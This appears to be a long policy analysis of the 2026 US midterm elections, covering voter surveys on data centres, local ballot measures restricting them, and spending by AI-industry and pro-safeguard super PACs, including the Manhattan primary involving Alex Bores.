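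Election surveys mostly asked about data centres, so there is less evidence about two other fears, harm to children and loss of control over AI. Politicians have responded to fear for children, for example in the Senate committee's unanimous vote for rules on children's use of chatbots. The question in CNBC's poll closest to fear of losing control was whether companies should pause the development of advanced AI or continue while Congress works on regulations. Even among supporters of Trump's MAGA movement, 27% favoured a pause, while nearly 55% wanted development to continue. But people may want a pause because they fear for their jobs, so the question only roughly measures fear of losing control.

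### How many votes does the fear decide?

Estimates of AI's salience to voters in November 2026 range from 1% to 57%. Most of the figures below come from *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026), which compares election surveys. The other two come from *It was a data center election after all* (Reason, 2026) and *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

| Survey | What it measured | Share |
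|---|---|---|
| TrueDot, first half of sample | Candidates' positions on data centres influenced the vote "a lot" or "some" | 57% |
| NBC exit poll | AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor | 56% |
| TrueDot, second half of sample | Data centres influenced the vote, after a yes-or-no question | 33% |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centres were crucial | About 25% |
| NBC exit poll | AI and data centres were crucial | 23% |
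| TrueDot | Data centres were the most important issue in the vote | 3% |
| NBC poll, October | AI data centres were the most important issue facing the country | 3% |
| Cygnal, after the election | AI drove the vote | 1% |

The high figures come from questions that let people call every issue important, and the low figures from questions that made them choose between issues. In NBC's exit poll, 90% of voters also called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89% the cost of living, 74% the war in Iran and 73% immigration enforcement. AI and data centres came well behind all four.

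TrueDot tested the effect of wording in a late October survey of 1,952 registered voters, split at random into two halves. It asked the first half how much candidates' positions on data centres influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It asked the second half whether those positions influenced their vote at all, and put a follow-up question only to people who said yes. In that half, just 33% reported any influence. Giving people an easy way to say no lowered the share who reported an influence by 24 points.

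OpenAI paid for the TrueDot survey and might have wanted a low number. Cygnal is a Republican firm, and Republicans had reasons to play the issue down. But NBC found the same 3% as TrueDot when it asked for the single most important issue. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war were also voters' top priorities in Gallup's October survey.

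A share as small as 3% can matter. In the earlier example, a House member should defy the industry if siding with it would lose her more than 1% of her voters. She would reach that threshold if a third of the people who named data centres as their top issue switched their vote over it. However, many of them probably always vote for the same party, and naming an issue to a pollster is much easier than abandoning a party over it.

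In the Cygnal poll, AI was the least-chosen reason for people's votes, at 1%. Yet when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Most of them would apparently welcome regulation but would not vote for a politician because of it.

### Was it an AI election?

Several accounts of the midterms give AI a large role. Mansoor (2026) argues in *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* that people voted against technology oligarchs by supporting candidates and measures that would block data centres. The Massachusetts researchers suggest that Republicans' ties to an unpopular industry may have contributed to their losses. But Smith (2026) observes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, that AI was rarely the headline issue of the campaign.

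The exit polls do not show whether opposition to data centres changed votes. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters who opposed data centres backed Democrats, and treats this as a benefit to the party. But 87% of Democrats opposed a data centre in their community, compared with 62% of Republicans. If equal numbers of each had voted, all for their usual party, 58% of opponents would have backed Democrats even if data centres had changed no votes.

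Polls commissioned by advocates have a similar weakness. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) covers a Hart Research exit poll for the campaign group Climate Power, which found that battleground voters preferred Democrats to Republicans on data centres by 21 points. But a party can have a large lead on an issue that few people vote on.

Some evidence also suggests that the issue did not help. Before the election, operatives from both parties told the New York Post that messages against data centres were performing poorly. Afterwards, an analysis of advertising found that Democrats who put data centres at the front of their ads tended to do worse than those who did not. The magazine Reason suggests that Republicans had by then turned against data centres too, so Democrats could not stand out by opposing them. Democrats in difficult races may also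 have been more willing to try the message, in which case the difficulty of their races would explain the results better than the ads do.

A candidate-choice experiment would be a better test. Researchers show people pairs of invented candidates and vary their party, background and policies at random. If a candidate who wants strict AI laws wins noticeably more often than an otherwise identical candidate who doesn't, the position itself attracts votes. Varying the party label would also show whether a Republican voter would ever vote for a Democrat because of that position.

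Without such a test, the safest conclusion is that AI was a secondary issue in a very good year for Democrats. Garofalo (2026), in *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results*, thinks the revolt mattered but grants that high prices, the war and the usual midterm swing against the president's party all predicted a Democratic win. Democrats took Senate seats in Texas, South Carolina and Iowa, and a swing that wide is hard to explain with any single local grievance. The election could still have large effects on the industry. Smith reports that technology shares fell by $2.5 trillion in the days after the vote, which suggests that investors expected a Democratic Congress to act on AI, whatever voters' reasons for electing it.

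### The local votes on data centres

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and the side that wanted limits won 40 of them (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). Voters approved 27 restrictions or statements of opposition and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped or endorsed data centres. Lundry counts 47 measures and 46 wins for the side that wanted limits, partly by including more moratoriums in Maine. In Lundry's count, about 260,000 people voted and 73% chose that side.

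| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for the restrictive side |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory votes on whether people want data centres | 10 | 81% |
| Votes on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Bans on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratoriums and pauses | 7 | 74% |
| Bans above a size or power limit, usually 25 megawatts | 14 | 71% |
| General rules on large developments or zoning | 5 | 51% |
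| Financial conditions on a tax break | 1 | 87% |

Opponents of data centres won by the largest margins when the vote concerned a specific site. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% of voters overturned the council's rezoning of about 546 acres of rural land for data centres, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier. The opponents' only loss was in Harwood, North Dakota, where about three-quarters of its 430 voters rejected a measure that would have required an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. In Grove City, Ohio, a rule requiring a public vote on big developments passed with only 55%.

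These places were not a random sample of the country. More than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026), so they came from towns where somebody was angry enough to collect signatures. Ohio alone held 21 of them. The average measure drew about 5,500 votes, and together the measures involved well under 1% of the people who voted that day. Towns that badly need tax revenue may feel differently. Andrew Mamo, an adviser to Democratic campaigns, said in the Newsweek webinar covered by Mills that parts of the country are looking for economic development and could benefit from data centres.

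Still, the results look close to national opinion. The restrictive side won about 77% of the vote on the median measure, and the NBC and CBS exit polls both found that 76% of voters opposed a data centre in their own community. If unusual local anger had produced these landslides, voters in these towns should have been more hostile than the national average. The towns may differ from others mainly in having held a vote.

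Volunteers seem to have done much of the campaigning against data centres. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, a group of residents collected the signatures for an earlier measure, which passed with 66% in April, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026). The measure asked whether voters should have to approve special tax districts worth more than $10 million, which cities also use for data centres, but its text did not mention data centres. In Ohio, a grassroots group called Conserve Ohio supported measures in ten cities and villages and won them all, according to Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026). Build American AI, an affiliate of the super PAC Leading the Future, campaigned heavily on the other side in Ohio. An analysis by the news site DeSmog put its television spending at $2.54 million or more.

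More money would probably have saved very few data centres, although the industry could have afforded to fight every local vote. Reversing its 46 defeats would have required about 60,000 people to switch sides. Spending on Proposition 22 in California came to $138 for each vote that would have had to switch to change the result. At that rate, 60,000 votes would have cost about $8 million, much less than the $1 billion that Meta plans to spend on one data centre in Piqua, Ohio. But those 60,000 people were 23% of everyone who voted. The tobacco industry's very effective 2012 campaign coincided with a fall of only about 17 points in support for a tax, and it faced weaker opposition than the three-quarters of voters who opposed data centres.

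Voters in Piqua approved an outright ban on data centres and also recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed Meta's plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*; Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Arnold's theory of inattentive voters predicts this, because a data centre's effects arrive soon, fall on neighbours and are easy to trace to the officials who voted for it.

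Ohio may soon test the idea on a larger electorate. The state had 125 local moratoriums on data centres before the election (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*), and campaigners want a constitutional amendment against large data centres on the 2027 ballot. Kasler (2026), in *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers*, explains that November's record turnout has made this harder, because Ohio sets the required number of signatures as a share of the votes cast for governor. Voters turned out partly in anger, and in doing so raised the number of signatures the campaigners need.

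### The statewide campaigns

Democrats who campaigned against data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised a moratorium until the state passed laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. She beat the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, even though he had announced a pause on permits in August while regulators studied the effects of data centres. *Big tech has itself to blame for the data center backlash* (Waldman, 2026) describes the pause, which came after Abbott had spent years attracting data centres.

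In Ohio's Senate race, Sherrod Brown ran ads calling his Republican opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers in Ohio". The Republican Senate campaign committee reportedly called data centres an anchor around Husted's neck in a memo. Brown won by about five points, although crypto groups spent $64 million trying to stop him. Data centres gave him a much clearer argument against the technology industry than crypto could have.

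It is hard to know how many votes this was worth in either state, since Democrats also won where data centres were less prominent. The behaviour of Republican candidates is more informative. *The GOP's Data Center Panic* (Elliott, 2026) describes Republicans in Texas, Michigan and Florida turning against data centres during the summer, less than a year after state leaders had been offering developers incentives. They did so before anyone had voted, so the threat of losing votes seems to have deterred them, much as a super PAC's threat to spend against them might.

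### AI, or the electricity bill?

Voters who oppose data centres mostly give reasons that would apply to any large factory that uses a lot of power and water. When TrueDot asked what worried people about data centres, 23% chose higher electricity bills, 15% the harms of AI, 15% strain on the grid and 13% water use. In the Massachusetts survey, people answered in their own words, and 28% mentioned the environment while 15% mentioned their quality of life, including noise. AI itself was not the most common complaint in either survey. The top concerns differed partly because one survey separated water from other environmental worries.

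Voters also oppose data centres more when they are closer to home. In a Stockton University poll of New Jersey voters, 40% opposed them in the country as a whole, 52% in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. Fear of what AI might do to the world doesn't easily explain this increase, since it would give voters little reason to care which town the data centres were in.

The issue became tied to the cost of living. In a University of Houston poll, 76% of Texas voters expected a new local data centre to raise their electricity bill. In Georgia, Democrats won control of the state's utility commission for the first time since 1996, after two years of campaigns in which data centres' effect on bills was a contentious issue. Lundry argues that data centres were the one part of the rise in prices that people could see and vote against.

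Voters also wanted control over the decisions. In TrueDot's survey, 28% said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, compared with 23% who cited the facilities themselves. Wilmington's project probably wasn't going ahead anyway, so voters there had little to gain besides control from overturning the decision on it.

Fear of AI still made some difference. Brent Buchanan, who runs Cygnal, heard people in focus groups describe data centres as "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether they would be used for surveillance. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said at the same webinar that wider anxiety about AI shaped how people saw the buildings, though he did not think their complaints about water and bills were irrational. People might tolerate a car plant that used as much electricity, because it would employ their neighbours.

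Restrictions on data centres could slow AI development, whatever the motive behind them. Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to restrict them hold about 45% of planned US capacity. But a developer can satisfy these voters by paying for its own power plant or building somewhere else, and neither would make an AI model safer. A legislator who wants credit for standing up to AI companies can vote to protect household electricity bills without taking a position on safety testing.

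### Democrats, Republicans and Trump

Democrats are more hostile to data centres, but most Republicans oppose them too.

| Survey | Question | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Massachusetts, August | Oppose data centres in their community | 76% | 52% |
| CNBC, October | Support a data centre nearby | 4% | 24% |
| CBS exit poll, November | Oppose a data centre in their community | 87% | 62% |

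CNBC's Republican figure includes independents who lean towards the party. The partisan gap was smaller in local votes. Persily saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas among the places that passed restrictions, perhaps because people there were judging a particular proposal rather than a national argument.

Voters often adopt their party leader's view of an issue they have not thought much about. Trump praised data centres through the summer and autumn, but Politico reported in August that his support had not stopped the industry's losses, according to Raw Story's *Trump-backed industry 'completely blindsided' by growing revolt* (2026). Even among MAGA supporters, who should have been the most willing to follow him, only 29% in CNBC's poll would support a data centre within ten miles of their home, while 40% would oppose one. Trump's own operatives did not rely on his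 influence either. An offshoot of his super PAC sent voters in North Carolina a mailer attacking a Democratic House candidate over data centres, according to Raw Story's *Trump operatives caught torching his ‘Golden Goose’ in misleading attack mailer* (2026).

Trump's supporters were much closer to him on AI development in general, and wanted it to continue by two to one. They may have held that view already, so the poll cannot show that he persuaded them. But the result fits the idea that a leader has more influence over people's views on an abstract question than on a data centre near their homes. AI safety laws are an abstract question for most people. If Trump campaigned against them while Democrats campaigned for them, Republican voters would be more likely to side with their party than they were over data centres, and a Republican legislator who sided with the industry would risk losing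 fewer of them.

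## What did AI super PACs achieve in the 2026 elections?

Companies that oppose AI safety laws might win without much resistance if the laws remain an abstract question for most voters. Investors and executives funded a large attempt to defeat such laws in 2026. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). But much of that money came from people who wanted stricter laws, so the industry's main network had a well-funded rival.

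### The networks and their donors

The industry's network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 and closely copied Fairshake. It has one arm for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. Fairshake's spokesman, Josh Vlasto, runs the network with the Republican consultant Zac Moffatt. Its affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, has a questionnaire on AI policy for candidates. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* takes this as a sign that the nonprofit might grade candidates, as Stand With Crypto does. The network wants light regulation and a single national standard that would preempt state laws.

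The network's first backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the software company Perplexity and the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million*). Sataua reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each and that Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. These gifts roughly equal the $75 million the network had reported raising by the end of June 2026, so it depends on even fewer donors than Fairshake. In the spring it claimed to have raised $125 million. Some of that may have been pledges or money for the nonprofit, but claiming a large sum also makes the network's threat more frightening.

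News reports often link the network to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) states that the company has given nothing to any super PAC, does not direct Leading the Future and regards the Brockmans' gifts as personal. However, Transformer's *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was involved early on, taking part in conversations in 2025 about the need for industry-friendly policies. Lehane had earlier run Airbnb's policy team and much of Coinbase's political work.

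Helping both parties annoyed the White House. *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* quotes a person familiar with Trump's thinking who called the network's hiring of Vlasto, a former aide to Chuck Schumer, "a slap in the face." By late October, pro-industry groups had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats, according to Rouhandeh (2026) in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*.

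Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, founded the rival network in November 2025. Its central organisation is a nonprofit, Public First Action, which is linked to three super PACs: Public First, Jobs and Democracy (for Democrats) and Defending Our Values (for Republicans). The network favours stronger AI safeguards and opposes preempting state laws until federal rules are strong enough to replace them. It had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

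Meta's separate committees worked mostly on state legislative races, so the federal totals largely leave them out.

### What Anthropic's money may pay for

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Many news organisations assumed that the first gift would pay for campaign ads. In April, Transformer, a publication about AI policy, asked whether the gift complied with a law that bars government contractors from making political contributions. Anthropic then revealed that it had forbidden the group to use the money to influence federal elections (Transformer, *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*). In July, Anthropic (2026) said that the group may not use either gift to influence candidate elections at any level of government, and that both are for public education and policy work.

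Public education ads can closely resemble campaign ads. Public First Action ran an ad saying that New Jersey needed leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer and asking viewers to call him in support of AI safeguards. The ad does not necessarily count as political activity under tax rules, because it never told viewers how to vote.

Restricted money can also let a nonprofit spend more on elections. A nonprofit of this kind may not make elections its primary activity, which usually means keeping election spending below half of its total. A group with $40 million in unrestricted money can therefore spend just under $20 million on elections. If a company gives it another $40 million for education alone, the group can spend nearly all of its original $40 million on elections.

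Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to a super PAC that favours regulation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*. The company also has a traditional PAC that makes hard-money contributions to candidates of both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Employees may each give it up to $5,000 a year.

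Transformer argued in April that the confusion had helped Public First, since politicians and donors believed it had Anthropic's wealth behind its campaigns. It warned that without that wealth, the network might be "a paper tiger". The network's super PACs had then disclosed only $3.48 million in election spending. But by late June, groups favouring safeguards had spent nearly $28 million on elections, compared with $22 million on the industry's side, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. Most of the $28 million went to a single candidate.

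### The attack on Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member and former Palantir engineer, co-wrote the RAISE Act, an AI safety law that the governor signed in December 2025 after softening it. He was also running for an open House seat in Manhattan, in one of the country's most Democratic districts. Leading the Future announced in November 2025 that it would oppose him. Vlasto and Moffatt accused him of pushing legislation that would "handcuff" the country's ability to lead on AI jobs and innovation.

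Bores's campaign saw the attack as a warning to others. Alyssa Cass, a strategist working with the campaign, said the industry wanted members of Congress to see regulating AI as political suicide (Janssen, 2026, *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*). This would explain why a national network cared so much about one state legislator.

According to Duong, a researcher at the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform, Think Big's ads linked Bores to Palantir's work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations. The ads did not ask Manhattan Democrats to oppose AI regulation. Bores says he left Palantir over its immigration work. Lonsdale, one of the network's backers, co-founded Palantir.

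Bores's defenders gave his opponents another argument. Leading the Future claimed that Anthropic and its allies were buying the seat, and other candidates repeated this in debates. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, told Bores that he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic" (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). Ads supporting a candidate can therefore hurt that candidate too, at least when voters learn who paid for them.

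Little public polling exists from before the attack. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, told Axios that Bores was in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. By 19 June, *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center* (Nichols, 2026) described Bores and another Assembly member, Micah Lasher, as something like joint front-runners. Lasher had the support of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and much of the local party, and observers expected him to win.

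Lasher won on 23 June. With 87% of ballots counted, he had 39.1% of the vote to Bores's 35% (Strauss, 2026, *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat*). The Information puts the margin at about 5,000 votes.

The industry gained little in policy from Lasher's victory. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). In his victory speech he told both AI camps that he would not take his cues from either of them on protecting children, jobs or the environment. Although Carson's groups spent millions trying to elect Bores, Carson had said the week before that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and that his side would win either way.

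### How much the two sides spent

The published totals for the race differ mainly because they count different groups.

| Published total | Where it appears | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $21 million | Leading the Future's statement to Janssen | Five super PACs supporting Bores |
| $21.3 million | Sledge | Leading the Future and Public First only, for and against Bores |
| $27 million | Rogelberg | All AI groups: $19 million for Bores and $8 million against |
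| Nearly $30 million | The Information | AI-affiliated groups, for and against |
| More than $40 million | Sataua | All outside spending, including groups unconnected with AI |

The first two figures are similar only by coincidence. If Leading the Future spent about $8.1 million of the $21.3 million in the second row, Public First's network spent roughly $13 million. That would leave about $6 million of the pro-Bores total for other groups, such as the one funded by Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire and Anthropic investor, who pledged $3.5 million. Sataua credits Public First with about $15 million, perhaps because that count covers a later period or includes another committee. Leading the Future put pro-Bores spending at $21 million, about $2 million above Rogelberg's figure, and did not explain in its statement how it reached that number.

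The $27 million that AI groups spent is the most useful figure for comparing the two sides of the AI fight. Bores's defenders outspent his attackers by more than two to one. But Lasher also had other help, including $10 million from former mayor Michael Bloomberg, so Bores did not have a two-to-one advantage in the race as a whole. The count reported by Strauss implies that roughly 118,000 people voted, which means AI groups spent about $230 per voter.

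### Did the attack fail?

Kelsey Piper called the attack a failure the day before Bores lost. In *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, Piper (2026) argues that Fairshake's method worked because most voters were not following crypto. Piper says Americans are starting to care intensely about AI, so Leading the Future had made "a bet against AI's own importance" and was losing it.

Bores's loss weakens this argument less than it might seem, because he came close and the winner held similar views on AI. Calvin credits the backlash against the attack with bringing Bores within a few thousand votes of a seat in Congress. Calvin was an ally, and serious candidates in open primaries usually rise from single digits anyway as voters learn their names. But it is hard to believe that Bores would have received $19 million of support without the attack. Carson's network existed to counter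 Leading the Future, and Larsen said he got involved because of the threats against candidates like Bores.

Even after that support arrived, the attack may have caused Bores to lose. If he lost by 5,000 votes, 2,500 voters switching to him from Lasher would have produced a tie, so Leading the Future needed to win over that many people, at about $3,200 each. An attack could plausibly be that effective, even in a race saturated with ads. The network may therefore have made Bores a contender and then caused his defeat. Leading the Future did not celebrate, which Calvin took as a sign that it knew it was not responsible. It may also have seen little to celebrate in Lasher's victory.

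Piper's explanation for the backlash is less convincing. Rogelberg cites a Blue Rose Research survey in which AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39. A well-funded defence could have made Bores well known even if few voters had cared about AI beforehand. The attack also gave him a story to tell about himself, and reporters a reason to cover it. A similar attack on a candidate with no rich defenders would better test Piper's explanation, but no attack of that size took place in 2026.

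The attack also helped the other side raise money. Public First Action raised $20 million, more than twice what Leading the Future had spent against Bores, in roughly the last ten days of June, around the time of the primary. Its organisers attributed this to anger at the industry's spending.

### Did it still frighten other legislators?

Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs the trade group Chamber of Progress, thinks both networks were partly sending a message to other politicians. Leading the Future wanted them to expect an attack if they regulated AI without the industry's input, while Public First wanted them to expect help. On this view, Bores's defeat could deter other politicians because it hurt his career, even if his replacement votes the same way.

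The race gave state legislators reasons for both fear and comfort. Far more money was spent defending Bores than attacking him, but few other legislators could count on that. At the end of June, Public First's three super PACs had about $1.8 million in cash, while Leading the Future had $31 million. The nonprofit could have given its super PACs more, though only within the limits on its election work. A second target might therefore have faced the same attack with much less help.

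Leading the Future did not mount a second attack on that scale, though it still had $34 million in late October, enough for several. It may have decided that attacking a regulator was bad publicity, or found no other sponsor of an AI law in a race where an attack would be useful. Either way, a threat becomes less credible when the group making it has the money to carry it out and does not.

Some candidates campaigned against the industry's money and won. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, had refused to drop an AI transparency bill despite White House pressure. He denounced AI super PACs during his campaign for the state Senate and won on the same day that Bores lost. Axios concluded from that day's results that challenging the industry was not proving politically toxic. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Bores told The Intercept that the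 spending had served to "elevate the issue of AI". But looking only at legislators who defied the industry underestimates how much its spending deterred others.

### The other primaries

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, according to Sledge, and 42% of it went to the Bores race. They had an easier time in other races. By April, industry groups had won nearly every race they had entered, according to *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor* (Shaw, 2026). White's election-night tally in *Election results* combines crypto and AI money. That spending met its goal in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats, missed it in four and had mixed results in four.

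Much of this reflects the choice of candidates. Think Big joined crypto groups in spending $2.8 million on Ritchie Torres, an incumbent in a very safe New York seat, who won so easily that the money looked unnecessary. In Alabama, AI and crypto groups put $13.7 million behind Barry Moore, who already had Trump's endorsement in the Republican Senate primary. The groups missed their goal in very few seats, but their losses were concentrated in expensive races, so 28% of the primary money in the tally was on the losing side.

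The industry's ads in other primaries also avoided AI. In Illinois, Think Big praised two former members of Congress, Jesse Jackson Jr. and Melissa Bean, for their past votes for the Affordable Care Act, a health insurance law popular with Democrats. A win for such a candidate would show that health care appeals to Democratic voters, not that they want light regulation of AI.

The networks' choices of candidates were not always obvious from their policy aims. Public First spent $960,000 helping Rhett Marques win a Republican House primary in Alabama, and $263,000 to $274,000 supporting Pete Ricketts in Nebraska's Republican Senate primary. Like the industry's networks, it helped politicians of both parties in the hope that they would later support its legislation.

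### The retreat from competitive races

After the primaries, the AI networks mostly stayed out of the races that would decide control of Congress. Sledge found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. WIRED reported that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats (cited in Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent.

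Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people hated data centres and feared losing their jobs. If he is right, visible help from the industry could have hurt a candidate, so it made sense to stay out of competitive general elections. But there were other reasons to stay out. Ads change fewer votes when voters can rely on party labels. By June, Kovacevich already expected Democrats to win Congress, and an industry that wanted both parties to support a national law had reason not to antagonise the likely majority.

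South Carolina was the main exception. American Mission and a super PAC that supports data centres spent $4.8 million backing Republican senator Darline Graham, including money for her primary runoff. White and Rouhandeh give lower totals, $4.1 million and $4.5 million respectively, probably because they used earlier records or counted fewer groups. By Rouhandeh's count, Graham received more than three times as much from the industry's side as any other candidate.

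Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, ran ads calling her "Data Center Darline". Andrews won by 51.1% to 46.7%. The nickname gave voters an easy way to connect Graham with an unpopular industry, but that doesn't mean the industry's money lost her the seat. Rouhandeh thinks the industry spent that much because it was desperate to keep allies, and a desperate industry tends to spend on candidates who are already in trouble.

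The groups probably spent too little to save Graham. If two million people voted, she lost by about 88,000 votes and needed just over 44,000 people to switch. At the $200 per vote that Sides and colleagues estimate for Senate races, that would have cost $8.8 million, nearly twice what the groups spent.

### AI money or a Democratic year?

The results below come from Sataua and White. They include candidates whom AI super PACs supported in the primary, since that spending also helped them reach the November ballot.

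| Race | AI group and amount | Candidate it helped | Result in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future and a data-centre super PAC, $4.8 million | Darline Graham (Republican) | Lost by 4.4 points |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, just over $1 million | Mike Rogers (Republican) | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 in the primary | Rhett Marques (Republican) | Lost |
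| Florida 25th District | Public First, $857,000 | Scott Singer (Republican) | Lost by 5.1 points |
| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future, $260,000 | Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | Won by 5.1 points |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 | Susan Collins (Republican) | Lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First, $600,000 against the incumbent | Manny Rutinel (Democrat) | Won |
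| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future, $590,000 | Aaron Flint (Republican) | Lost by about 6 points |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 in the primary | Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | Lost by about 3 points |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $274,000 in the primary | Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Won by 6.6 points |

Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group outside the two main networks. It also spent smaller amounts supporting Republicans who lost in Iowa and Kansas.

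The results in this table follow party much more closely than AI policy. Both Democrats won, one with help from the industry's network and the other with help from its rival. Seven of the eight Republicans lost. The clearest example is Florida, where the networks backed opposing candidates. Public First spent more than three times as much as Leading the Future but lost because it had backed the Republican.

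Democrats took at least seven Senate seats from Republicans, according to *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026). Two of these were in Texas and North Carolina, where White's account of the industries' competitive races lists no AI spending. If Republicans could lose those seats without AI money, Graham's defeat in South Carolina does not need a special explanation.

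Other rich donors on the Republican side also did badly that night, whether or not their spending was about AI. *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the candidate Elon Musk backed in Texas lost, and that the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) tries to connect the losses to candidates' records on AI. It found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost were "boosters" on its AI policy scale. But congressional Republicans as a group leaned towards the booster end on data centres, so boosters may have been nearly as common among Republicans who held equally competitive seats and survived. Newsweek would need to compare the two groups to show that the losers' records hurt them.

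The swing could still obscure a small effect of AI money. The useful comparison is between Graham, or Husted in Ohio, and other Republicans on the same ballot, especially in counties with proposed data centres. Without it, the general election is weak evidence about AI money. It does not show that the money hurt candidates or suggest that it saved any.

### What the two sides made of it

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". That is generous to its own record, since its candidates lost in Manhattan, Alabama and Florida. It can fairly claim a success in Colorado, where Rutinel unseated the Republican Gabe Evans with help from Public First and a Larsen-funded super PAC. However, Rutinel was a Democrat running in a very good year for the party.

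Leading the Future has changed how it describes itself. At its launch it promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" and the politicians who supported them. On primary day it insisted that "any claim that we oppose regulation is flat wrong", and after Bores lost, Vlasto spoke of backing candidates who wanted a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails". The group still wanted national rules in place of state ones, so it may have changed only its wording, but it would have had no reason to do so if it thought voters would never notice the issue.

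Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan. He said this although OpenAI's president was one of the largest donors. But Altman had a reason to distance his company from an unpopular cause, and he was speaking before the general election. Kovacevich was more cautious, telling Rogelberg in June that it was too early to call either side's strategy a complete success or failure.

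### Does the crypto method suit AI?

Piper expected the method to fail because people care about AI. The 2026 results cannot confirm this, because Fairshake, which campaigned for a much more obscure issue, also lost most of its competitive general elections. Both industries did well in primaries where they backed likely winners and badly in November when they backed endangered Republicans. If fear of AI had been the main problem, Leading the Future should have done noticeably worse than Fairshake in similar races, and there is little sign that it did.

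A clearer difference from crypto is that AI money is divided. When Fairshake attacked Katie Porter in 2024, no rival crypto donor came to her defence, whereas Bores had the support of a rival AI donor within months. In Wilson's terms, the contest over AI safety laws had begun to move from entrepreneurial politics towards interest-group politics. The split makes attacks more expensive and more visible, even when voters have other priorities.

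Public fear probably helped create that opposition. Larsen and the donors who gave Public First $20 million in late June may have cared about AI far more than the average voter, but they had reason to think their side was popular. Carson has argued that his network can manage with less money because public opinion is on its side. In Manhattan, however, it took $19 million to get Bores to 35%, and the next legislator Leading the Future attacks may have much less.

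## Has industry money shaped AI safety laws?

Before Alex Bores lost his primary, New York's governor had replaced most of the AI safety law Bores co-wrote. Comparing the drafts shows what changed, but it is harder to tell how much the industry's election money caused, because some of the biggest changes to AI bills came before AI super PACs existed.

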